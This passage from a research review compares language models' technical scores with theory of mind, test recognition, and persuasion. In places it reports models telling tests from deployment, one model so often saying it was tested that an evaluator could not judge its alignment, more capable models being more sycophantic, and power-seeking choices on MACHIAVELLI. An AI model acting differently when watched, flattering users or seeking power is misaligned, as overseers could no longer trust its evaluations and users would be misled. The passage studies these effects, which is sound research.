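However, the preferred model differs from the ordinary one both by including size and by transforming the scores to straighten out the S-shaped curves. Kearns fitted another version with the transformation but without size, and its first factor also held 41%. The fall from 72% therefore came from the transformation. Zhu had attributed the fall to size and chosen the 15-point threshold on that basis. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake but did not change the threshold.

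The correlation's fall from 0.64 to 0.48 is better evidence about size, and 0.48 is far from zero. Kearns also found that size alone predicted scores on a hidden task poorly. For the highest-scoring models, predictions from size had an average error of 3.56, compared with 1.16 for predictions from the preferred statistical model's factors.

The 0.48 may still include an effect of release date. Two models with 7 billion parameters can differ greatly if one came out a year later and was trained on better data. The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because the leaderboard's models share only 64 basic designs.

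### Comparing models from the same period

Another way to limit the effect of date is to compare models released around the same time. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer, did this with four tests: MMLU (general academic knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (coding). The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven from April to September 2024. The share fell to 64% for models from the following period, when developers introduced reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

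The 64% figure comes from four models, which is too few to show that the shared factor weakened. Once the scores are standardised, four models can differ in only three independent ways, so three components account for all the variance. Even if the four tests were unrelated, the first component would explain roughly 60% on average. The observed 64% could therefore occur whether the abilities have separated or remain closely linked. According to Krakauer's appendix, parallel analysis cannot be applied to this period, and the apparent second factor is a descriptive observation.

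The earlier decline is more credible. With GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) added as a fifth test, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes this to developers beginning to specialise. It may instead have happened because models were approaching the maximum score on the easier tests. When nearly every model gets more than 90% of school mathematics questions right, most of the remaining differences are noise, which does not correlate with other scores.

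Krakauer also removed the time trend from the scores of all 19 models that had taken the five tests. Release date explained 47% to 72% of the variance in scores, depending on the test. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77%. Every pair of tests remained positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.71.

A separate calculation removed the first component itself. The ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. Krakauer concluded that getting better at one skill means getting worse at another. But most of this pattern results from the calculation. The five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so removing it is almost the same as subtracting each model's own average. A model that scores above its own average on one test must score below it on another. With five tests, this alone produces an average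 correlation of about −0.25.

| Study | Sample | Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Zhu, one row per model | 89 models, 12 tests | Release date | First factor's share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |
| Kearns | 4,395 models, 19 tasks | Model size | Average rank correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
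| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 tests | Release date | First component's share of total variance | 90% | 77% |

The measures differ, so the sizes of the falls are not directly comparable. In every row, though, most of the shared pattern remains after the adjustment.

### Release date also reflects real progress

One objection to adjusting for release date is that it removes too much, because the date stands in for whatever changed between one generation of models and the next. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) divides the growth in test scores into the effects of scaling, progress shared across the industry, advantages of particular companies and features of individual models. Release date can reflect at least the first two.

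Zhu accepts this point and does not treat the removed part as noise. For example, a better way to select pretraining text might make the next generation of models better at both chemistry and predicting what people will do. The two competences would then have a real common cause, but adjusting for release date would remove its effect along with any coincidental trend.

The unadjusted correlation is more useful for judging whether technical and strategic competence will keep rising together, because future models will also benefit from newer data and methods. The adjusted correlation is more useful for comparing models on sale in the same month, for example to judge whether the model that programs best is also likely to negotiate best.

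Both figures describe only the differences between models, not how many pass a given threshold. The ADeLe Team, a research group that rates tasks by the abilities they require, makes a related criticism of factor analysis. If nearly all models in a table have an ability, or nearly all lack it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, so it does not appear as a factor.

### One underlying ability or many

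The adjustments also don't explain why models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Greg Burnham examined this in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. He kept tests created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from similar models. The first principal component explained about half the variance and gave every test a positive weight. The second was borderline statistically significant.

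The second component had positive weights for tests in which a model works through a long task, and negative weights for tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

The test with the largest weight on this component was The Agent Company, the simulated software firm where some tasks require information from colleagues. The next largest positive weights went to tests of operating a computer desktop and building factories in the video game Factorio. These tests don't share a need to work with other people, which might have suggested a strategic ability. The component is therefore better evidence that long tasks differ from mathematics and vision than that strategic competence differs from technical competence.

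Burnham describes two worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. These abilities improve together because customers want models that can do many things, and developers pay to improve all of them.

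Some AI systems have had narrow skills and others broad ones. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played the board game Go better than any human but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks.

In the deep world, a developer who wanted only a better engineer would also get a better strategist. In the contingent world, models would become better strategists only if developers worked on it, perhaps because customers wanted help with sales or negotiation, and a developer could choose not to.

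Score tables cannot show whether models share one underlying ability or developers improved each skill separately, because the tables record only the results of training, not the work behind them. If a large developer spends twice as much as a small one on both coding and negotiation, its models may lead in both, just as they would if one underlying ability had improved. Factor analysis would find a dominant factor in either case.

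Burnham considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI's later *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that the lead in software engineering had continued but the gap in mathematics might be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had scores on Epoch's mathematics index within one point of their general index scores. Skill in coding may have eventually spread to mathematics, or Anthropic may have started to work harder on mathematics.

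These specialised indices also cannot show whether one field is advancing faster than another, because the method rescales them all to match the general index (Epoch AI, *Domain-specific ECI*).

Adding more abilities to the statistical model does not settle the question either. A version of the Epoch index from summer 2026 estimates four abilities for each model instead of one: solving abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, carrying out long tasks, and answering older sets of questions. None of these is social or strategic. This version predicts missing scores better than a single index, but only 6% of the table is filled in, and without extra assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. One of the assumptions that made the runs agree was that each release in a model family tends to improve on the one before, which builds the effect of time into the result.

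Burnham suggests testing models on an unusual task they have not seen in training, then checking whether the scores correlate with the general component. The deep explanation predicts a strong correlation, while the contingent explanation predicts a weak one because no developer would have worked on that ability. Burnham cautions that outside researchers cannot be sure what is unusual for a model, since they do not know what was in its training data. Burnham adds that tests on which leading models do badly tend to attract more attention, which could make weak correlations look more common than they are.

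One good test would compare models of similar age and size on a strategic task that developers had not trained them for. An experiment that changed the training itself would be more decisive. For example, researchers could give one of two identical models extra technical training and then test both on strategy.

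## Comparing social and situational understanding with technical ability

Few researchers have given models a strategic task that developers had not trained them for. Most have measured narrower abilities that strategy depends on, such as how well a model understands people and its own situation. Scores on these tests show whether models that are strong in science and programming also have these abilities, but not whether they are good strategists.

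### Correlating a new test with general ability

Researchers often study this by combining several established tests into one general capability score for each model. They then correlate that score with results on the new test across many models. They can also check whether models with nearly equal general scores do equally well on the new test.

Ren, Basart and colleagues used a version of this method in *Safetywashing* (2024). They suspected that many tests advertised as measures of AI safety measured general ability instead. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve tests, including school and competition mathematics, medical questions, general academic knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The score was the model's position on the first principal component of the test results, which explained 70.8% of the variance. They then calculated the rank correlation between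 this score and the models' results on each safety test.

For comparison, Ren and colleagues noted that scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, correlate at about 0.82. Their capability tests correlated with each other at 0.68 on average, and they called any correlation below 0.40 low. But with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.40 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7.

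Scores on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, correlated with the capability score at 0.82. This is evidence that one kind of social knowledge rises with general ability. The correlation may also reflect scale, because ETHICS scores correlated just as strongly with the computation used in training.

Tests of behaviour gave very different results. The correlation was −0.67 for a sycophancy test on which higher scores meant less sycophancy, so more capable models were more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. It was −0.50 for MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games. These tests mainly measure what models tend to do, so the negative correlations do not mean that more capable models understand people less well.

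Small differences in a test's design can also change how its scores correlate with general ability. BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, has one set of questions that give enough information to answer and another set that don't. Scores on the first set correlated with capability at 0.77, and scores on the second at −0.37. We therefore can't predict whether a test's scores will follow general ability just from knowing that it covers social matters.

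### How much matched models can differ

Comparing two models with the same general score gives only weak evidence of how closely social understanding tracks general ability. Suppose a social test correlates with general ability at 0.82 and both sets of scores follow a bell curve. Predicting the social score from the general score would then give a typical error of √(1 − 0.82²), or 0.57 standard deviations. Two models with identical general scores would differ on the social test by 0.65 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.13 for two models chosen at random.

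Matching models on technical ability removes less than half of the usual gap in their social scores, even when the two are strongly correlated. Anyone who searches a long list of models for a matched pair with very different social scores will probably find one.

### What AwarenessBench measures

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 14,381 test items covering 15 abilities in four groups. "Awareness" here means the ability to represent and use information about something. The researchers tested 18 models released between March 2024 and August 2025, so the results do not cover the current generation.

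| Group | What the model has to do | Relation to strategic competence |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | List the facts it used to solve a mathematics problem, estimate its confidence on hard academic questions, fill in a self-assessment questionnaire | Weak |
| Self-awareness | Judge which questions it can answer, recognise actions that are impossible for an AI, identify its own writing, give consistent answers about its preferences | Partly situational awareness |
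| Social awareness | Track nested beliefs, understand implied meanings, judge customs in different countries, interpret social cues | Theory of mind and social knowledge |
| Situational awareness | Infer causes and effects from a passage, recognise misuse, plan how to stack blocks, tell testing from deployment | Mixed |

The last group is broader than situational awareness as AI safety researchers usually define it. Only the task of telling testing from deployment clearly fits that definition. In the planning task, the model might have to choose the moves that put an orange block on top of a red one, which is technical planning because no one else is involved.

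Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, followed by DeepSeek-R1 (64.2) and GPT-5 in its thinking mode (63.6). Smaller and older models generally did worse. This is consistent with awareness following general ability, but age and size could also explain it.

The researchers also gave 153 of the questions to 36 people: 12 high-school students, 12 PhD students and 12 engineers. The engineers averaged 66.7, almost the same as the best model's 66.8 on those questions, while the median model scored 57.9. Models were weakest relative to people in metacognition and self-awareness. Part of that gap comes from the scoring. Three pilot participants made no mistakes when identifying their own writing, so the researchers gave everyone 100% on that task.

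The comparison of social ability is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues report that the median model beat the best human group by 26.9% on social awareness, but beat people on only one individual ability, which was telling testing from deployment. These results are hard to reconcile because the social score is an average of four individual abilities.

### Abilities that decline as the overall score rises

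Two of the 15 abilities were negatively correlated with the overall score, and one of them was having a stable self-image. To measure it, the researchers asked a model the same personal question ten times, such as its favourite ice cream flavour, then squared each answer's share of the ten responses and added up the squares. A model that says "vanilla" every time scores 1, while one that splits its answers evenly between two flavours scores 0.5. An AI can plan around other people well without giving consistent answers to such questions.

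The other was a model's ability to list the facts it had used to solve a mathematics problem. The researchers scored this only when the model's solution was correct. Stronger models solve more of the hard problems, so their averages may include more problems where the relevant facts are hard to identify. This could produce a negative correlation even if stronger models were no worse at tracking their own reasoning.

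These results show that some abilities do not improve with the rest, but neither ability is closely related to strategic competence. The correlations of technical skill with theory of mind and with recognising tests are more relevant.

### Is awareness a distinct capability?

Li and colleagues conclude that awareness is distinct from language modelling and reasoning. One of their main examples compares DeepSeek-R1 with Qwen3-235B-A22B. The two models have nearly the same rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, but their reported awareness scores differ by 24.2 points.

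That number cannot be right, because the gap between the highest and lowest of all 18 overall scores is only 20.3 points. A table in the appendix lists DeepSeek-R1 at 61.2 and Qwen3-235B-A22B at 44.2, a difference of 17.0. The scores in this table range from 37.8 to 61.2, lower than those in the main results, most likely because it leaves out the abilities the human participants were not tested on. The table's averages fit that smaller set.

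A difference of 17 points is still large, but little of it comes from social understanding. The overall score gives equal weight to the four groups, so each group contributes a quarter of its own gap:

| Group | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B-A22B | Contribution to the 17.0-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognition | 59.7 | 55.6 | 1.0 |
| Self-awareness | 57.3 | 28.3 | 7.3 |
| Social awareness | 57.8 | 45.4 | 3.1 |
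| Situational awareness | 69.9 | 47.4 | 5.6 |

If the table does cover only the smaller set, its self-awareness column measures only how well a model judges which hard academic questions it can answer. A model earns points when it says it can answer a question and gets it right, or says it can't and gets it wrong. The largest contribution to the gap therefore depends partly on technical knowledge, and the next largest depends partly on planning and causal inference.

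Chatbot Arena is also a poor way to match models on technical ability, because it measures which answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.62 between its ratings and general capability. Two models with the same Arena rating may differ considerably in mathematics or programming.

Across the 18 models in the appendix table, social awareness scores correlate with situational awareness scores at 0.61. Since the situational tasks include planning and causal inference, this is a rough estimate of how closely social understanding follows reasoning ability. It is similar to Epoch AI's median of 0.68 for pairs of mostly technical tests from different categories. With 18 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.8, and differences in the models' age and size probably account for some of the correlation.

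There are also clear exceptions. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B scored 21 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode on situational tasks, but 12 points lower on social tasks. The evidence supports a moderate link, though some models are uneven. This is a weaker claim than saying awareness is a distinct capability.

### Does training in reasoning improve theory of mind?

Reasoning models offer another way to study the link. Their reinforcement learning often uses mathematics and programming tasks, and it has greatly improved their technical skill. If theory of mind depends on the same underlying ability, this training should improve it too.

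*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reasoning and non-reasoning models on three multiple-choice tests. HiToM uses stories with deceptive characters and up to four levels of nested belief, as in "Where does Sophia think Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is?" ToMATO uses conversations between characters, and ToMBench covers a broad range of beliefs, desires, emotions and intentions. The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower the reasoning model scored than the non-reasoning model in each pair.

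| Comparison | HiToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.6 |
| GPT-4o and o3 | +14.0 | −0.5 | +2.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | −14.5 | −3.3 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning off and on | −7.7 | −5.7 | +5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off and on | +9.4 | −1.8 | +2.1 |
| Average | −1.0 | −2.9 | +2.8 |

Reasoning models did better in all five comparisons on ToMBench, worse in all five on ToMATO, and better in two of five on HiToM. The average difference across all 15 comparisons is close to zero.

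More reasoning sometimes lowered the scores. On HiToM, o3 scored 83.8% at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest. When Gong and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning after 1,500 tokens (word fragments) and made it answer, its HiToM score rose to 70.6%, from 48.1% in its normal reasoning mode. They conclude that long deliberation can harm performance on complex social questions.

A limit on answer length may explain some of these results. The researchers capped outputs at 2,048 tokens where the model's settings allowed it, which is about 8,000 characters of English at roughly four characters per token. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM were concentrated between 8,000 and 10,000 characters, which suggests that it often ran out of space before answering. Making a model answer early would fix that problem even if longer reasoning did no harm. The cap is a less convincing explanation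 for ToMATO, where long answers were less closely tied to errors.

De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. They gave psychological tests to GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3-mini and Claude. Claude got perfect scores on standard false-belief stories with its thinking mode on and off. On longer stories about what characters believed and intended, it scored 100% with thinking on and 92% with it off.

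The gap was larger on 14 questions that changed familiar stories in ways meant to mislead the model. Claude averaged 71% with thinking and 50% without. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without thinking, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes. When the researchers asked why, it corrected itself. De Haan and colleagues argue that the model already had the necessary ability and that reasoning helped the model apply it more reliably.

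Reasoning did not help with every change. In one story, a character leaves a flower on top of a chest, and someone moves it onto a suitcase while he is out. The flower is in plain view, so he should see it when he returns. Every model failed the questions about this kind of change. In its reasoning, Claude classified the story as a "classic false belief task" and predicted that he would look on the chest. The researchers suggest that the models could not picture the scene. Claude may instead have recognised a famous test and given that test's usual answer.

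The researchers also reanalysed published scores for older models. In FANToM, a test based on conversations, a model gets credit only if it answers every question in a set correctly. On the test's strictest measure, GPT-4o scored 11.1%, DeepSeek-R1 37.9% and o1-preview 44.4%. This kind of scoring magnifies differences in reliability. A model that answers each of five independent questions correctly 80% of the time gets the whole set right 33% of the time, but at 90% accuracy it would get the whole set right 59% of the time.

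Other results in the same data fit the claim of greater robustness less well. On ParaphrasedToMi, which rewrites simple false-belief stories, o1-preview got every false-belief question right, compared with 38.5% for GPT-4o. But on questions where the character's belief was true, o1-preview scored 36% and GPT-4o 80.5%. Some of o1-preview's apparent improvement may come from assuming more often that characters are mistaken. On the strictest FANToM measure, o3-mini scored only 1.9% at its highest reasoning effort.

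The two studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Gong and colleagues measured average accuracy on large sets of multiple-choice questions, with a length limit that may have penalised reasoning models. De Haan and colleagues used a few dozen questions, some designed to make models err, and benchmark scores that reward consistency. Neither study found that reasoning gives models a fundamentally new kind of social ability.

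These results suggest that training in reasoning improves theory of mind much less consistently than it improves mathematics and programming. This is some evidence that technical ability can advance faster than social understanding. But nearly all the reasoning models still did well on ToMATO and ToMBench, so the results are not evidence that a model can lose one and keep the other.

### Rating what each question requires

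A single question can require several abilities, which makes a test's overall score hard to interpret. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a system that rates each question from 0 to 5+ on 18 kinds of demand, including logical reasoning, several fields of knowledge, and "mind modelling and social cognition".

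A false-belief story like the one about Ben's keys may require level 4 mind modelling and level 0 quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which As are Bs and which Cs are Ds may require level 4 logic and no mind modelling. GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. Its ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.86 with the human consensus on a sample that people also rated.

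ADeLe measures a model's ability on one dimension by fitting an S-shaped curve to its success rate at each level. The model's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, an ADeLe score depends only on the model's own answers and the ratings of the questions, so adding new models does not change it. That makes it better suited to judging whether a model has both competences together, which requires a fixed threshold for each.

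Zhou and colleagues compared 15 models and found that knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, quantitative reasoning and mind modelling. The mind-modelling result surprised the researchers, and it is more favourable to a link between technical and social ability than the results on HiToM and ToMATO.

However, the mind-modelling score can also reflect abilities other than social ability. The researchers calculate it from questions on which no other demand is rated higher than mind modelling, but other demands can be rated equally high. For example, a question may be rated 4 for both mind modelling and logic. A model that improved only at logic could answer more of these questions correctly and appear to have become better at understanding people.

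The score is also based on few questions. According to the ADeLe Team's chart, the mind-modelling curves use 343 questions, compared with 3,785 for natural science, and only 13 of the 343 are at the highest level. If a model gets about half of those 13 right, its true success rate could be roughly 27 percentage points higher or lower. Most of the 20 tests contain almost no questions that require mind modelling.

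*Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, a post on LessWrong, combined the 18 dimensions into ten groups and plotted ADeLe scores for 21 models against their release dates. The best scores rose in every group, with no sign of a plateau, and at least one model passed level 5 in each. Level 5 corresponds to graduate education in most fields of knowledge.

This is among the more direct evidence for co-presence, since it puts mind modelling and technical knowledge on comparable scales. But different models may have passed level 5 in different groups, and level 5 in mind modelling may not be as hard to reach as level 5 in physics. No question is rated above 5, so the highest scores are extrapolations. The data exclude Claude models and cover only text questions, not interactions with people who respond to what the model does.

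### Recognising a test

Recognising that a prompt is part of a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, is a more direct sign of situational awareness than most AwarenessBench tasks. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites an early example from 2024, when Claude 3 Opus wrote during an information-retrieval task that it might be in a test. Clues that a prompt is a test can be simple, such as unusually formal wording or a tool for submitting answers.

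Researchers measure evaluation awareness either by asking the model whether a prompt comes from a test or by examining the model's internal activity. The second method uses a probe, a simple calculation on that activity used to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The usual score, AUROC, is the chance that the probe scores a random test prompt higher than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

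*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness follows a power law across four model families, meaning that each doubling in model size multiplies measured awareness by the same factor. Since larger models also tend to have better technical skills, evaluation awareness and technical skill would increase together predictably.

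Manek (2026) disputed this in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, noting that the earlier study typically had only one or two model sizes from each family. Manek tested 11 models from three families, using 200 test prompts and 200 deployment prompts.

| Model | Size (billion parameters) | Probe score (AUROC) | Accuracy when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
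| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 56% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.79 | 49% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 | 0.69 | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 | 0.75 | 62% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 | 0.73 | 59% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 | 0.76 | 77% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 | 0.59 | 51% |

With 400 prompts, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The differences between the three largest Qwen models are therefore too small to interpret, but the decline in Gemma 2 is real. Its largest model did no better than guessing. It may still have had as much information about its situation as the smaller models, because a model that gives every prompt the same label also scores 50%. However, the probe score also fell, which makes it less likely that the model was only repeating one label.

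A high probe score is not enough to establish situational awareness, because a probe can find information that the model does not use. In the third family, Llama 3.2, the model with 1 billion parameters had the highest probe score of all, 0.87, but was right only 51% of the time when asked, and 40% of its answers were unusable.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) also found that probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models examined, with scores above 0.7. The ability to distinguish them internally therefore seems common, though it does not grow steadily with size in every family. The paper also reports that an outside evaluator declined to judge whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model so often said it was being tested.

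These measurements are better evidence about the effect of size than of generation. Comparing models within one family holds the generation roughly constant, so Manek's results do not show whether newer models are better at recognising tests. AwarenessBench covers models released over about 17 months. Its scores for telling testing from deployment rose with the overall score, and more advanced models generally had higher overall scores. But the newer models there were often larger or trained to reason, so the effect of generation alone remains unknown. A cleaner study would give the same unpublished prompts to successive models of similar size and compare any improvement with their progress in mathematics and programming.

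## Comparing persuasion, bargaining and deception with technical ability

Theory-of-mind questions have fixed answers and involve no one who reacts to what the model writes. Succeeding against people in an argument or a negotiation is therefore better evidence of strategic competence.

### What an interactive test needs

An interactive test needs an opponent or audience, a measurable outcome and a baseline. The baseline matters because people's answers change even when nobody tries to persuade them. Someone who rates a policy at 1 out of 10 can only repeat that rating or raise it when asked again, so the model may not have caused a rise among such people. A control group that has no persuasive conversation shows how much of the change would have happened anyway.

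Bargaining results can be measured in money. Suppose a seller will accept no less than $600 for a laptop and a buyer will pay no more than $800. A deal creates a gain of $200 to divide, and a buyer who pays $650 keeps $150 of it, or 75%. But a model that bargains with copies of itself and always reaches a deal will average 50% across the two roles, however well it bargains. To compare models, researchers have to test them all against the same opponents.

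The choice of opponents can reverse a ranking. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players decide in each round whether to cooperate or defect. They earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Over ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates, always defecting earns 50 points and always cooperating earns 30. Against an opponent that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, always defecting earns only 14, while always cooperating still earns 30.

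Simulated international crises, in which each model plays a government, may not have an agreed measure of winning. A player who gives up an island to avoid a war does badly if the score counts territory and well if it counts lives. Frequent escalation is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect what a model is willing to do rather than how well it foresees the other side's response.

Persuasion is easier to measure, because researchers can simply ask people for their opinion before and after a conversation.

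### How much chatbots change political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, discussed it for two to ten turns with a model instructed to argue for one side, and then rated their agreement again. The statements covered 707 issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

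The conditions moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model, which suggests that the exchange itself makes the model more persuasive. A month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

Chatbots can also influence how people feel about candidates. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised experiments around national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, which found larger effects than video adverts usually have. In the American experiment, about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). Participants knew the AI would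 try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect in a real campaign could be different.

Hackenburg and colleagues also measured what made models more persuasive:

| Change | Added effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the training compute, open models with identical later training | 1.83 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.50 |
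| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Fine-tuning on about 9,000 successful conversations, open models | 0.26 (not significant) |
| A prompt to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.43 |

### Does persuasion come with general ability or from training?

The open models with identical later training give the cleanest evidence. The researchers trained them for ordinary conversation, not persuasion, yet the larger ones were more persuasive, so some persuasive ability seems to come by default as models grow. Compute is only a stand-in for technical competence here, since the study did not test mathematics, programming or science.

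The pattern was weaker among models that companies had trained further by their own methods. Their estimated gain from ten times the compute was 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok-3 (9.1), although they used an estimated five and twelve times as much training compute. Its 3.5-point lead over the earlier GPT-4o is slightly more than the overall trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed, and the update may have improved technical skill as well.

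Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that near-future gains in persuasion will probably come more from post-training and prompting than from scale. However, their most effective training method left the open models' weights unchanged. At each turn, the model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 earlier conversations picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama-3.1-8B from about 6 points to 9, at least as large as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

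The small model could evidently already write more persuasive replies than it usually gave. But it needed GPT-4o to choose them, so the result is not evidence that a small model can match GPT-4o on its own.

The models were most persuasive when they packed the conversation with factual claims, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Prompts based on moral reframing (appealing to the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's experiences) did worse than a plain instruction to be persuasive. Information about the individual participant added less than half a point.

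These experiments therefore measure only part of strategic competence. A model that quickly recalls many relevant facts can do well without planning much for the person it is trying to persuade. Since factual recall also helps with technical work, it could explain some of the link between persuasion and general ability.

### Comparing the same models on hacking, biology and persuasion

Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) provides the scores needed to compare persuasion with technical skill directly, because it measures both in the same models. The laboratory tested 18 models on various risks and recruited 8,913 people for its persuasion test, which covered nine topics such as nuclear power, self-driving cars and a ban on disposable plastics. Participants rated their support from 1 to 10 before and after a conversation of more than five turns, in which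 the model tried to move them away from their initial view.

The report's text mentions ten models in this test, but its table lists nine. Here are their results, in per cent:

| Model | People persuaded | Hacking (CyBench) | Laboratory errors found (BioLP-Bench) | Hazardous chemistry (WMDP) | Honesty under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 63.1 | 22.5 | 44.6 | 64.7 | 93.5 |
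| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58.3 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 72.3 | 74.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.4 | 25.0 | 20.9 | 78.9 | 48.0 |
| o4-mini | 54.3 | 22.5 | 45.1 | 71.8 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.1 | 20.0 | 37.0 | 79.4 | 48.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 47.2 | 2.5 | 12.0 | 69.4 | 70.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 47.2 | 5.0 | 14.7 | 65.0 | 48.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.5 | 17.5 | 14.9 | 69.9 | 50.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 41.1 | 7.5 | 18.2 | 64.5 | 48.1 |

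CyBench has 40 challenges in which a model must break into a system and find a hidden string of text. None involves tricking employees, so the score measures only technical hacking. In BioLP-Bench, a model must find the mistake that would ruin a laboratory procedure.

The models that were best at hacking also tended to be the most persuasive. The rank correlation between hacking and persuasion is 0.73, close to the 0.81 between the technical tests CyBench and BioLP-Bench. Persuasion correlates at 0.66 with BioLP-Bench and at 0.64 with the science test GPQA Diamond.

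These figures are imprecise. With nine models, a measured correlation of 0.73 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and solving one more CyBench challenge raises a model's score by 2.5 percentage points. The models' ages could also explain much of the pattern. All three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 72B) were among the four least persuasive. Among the six models from 2025, the correlation with CyBench falls to 0.56, but six models are too few to tell whether this drop is real.

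The persuasion test also had no control group. The laboratory counted any movement in the intended direction as a success, so some successes may be people drifting back from extreme answers. This would inflate the success rates, but it should affect all nine models similarly and is unlikely to change their order much. Drift alone doesn't explain the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 72B, because about 15% of people who talked to Claude moved away from its position, compared with 28% for Qwen.

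Whether any of these models had both competences depends on the thresholds. Claude 4 Sonnet had both if the thresholds are persuading most listeners and outperforming human experts on BioLP-Bench, where the experts averaged 38.4%. But by the laboratory's own early-warning levels, no model in the table had both competences, because only Claude 4 Sonnet passed the 60% level for persuasion and none came near the 40% level for CyBench.

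### Replacing people with an AI audience

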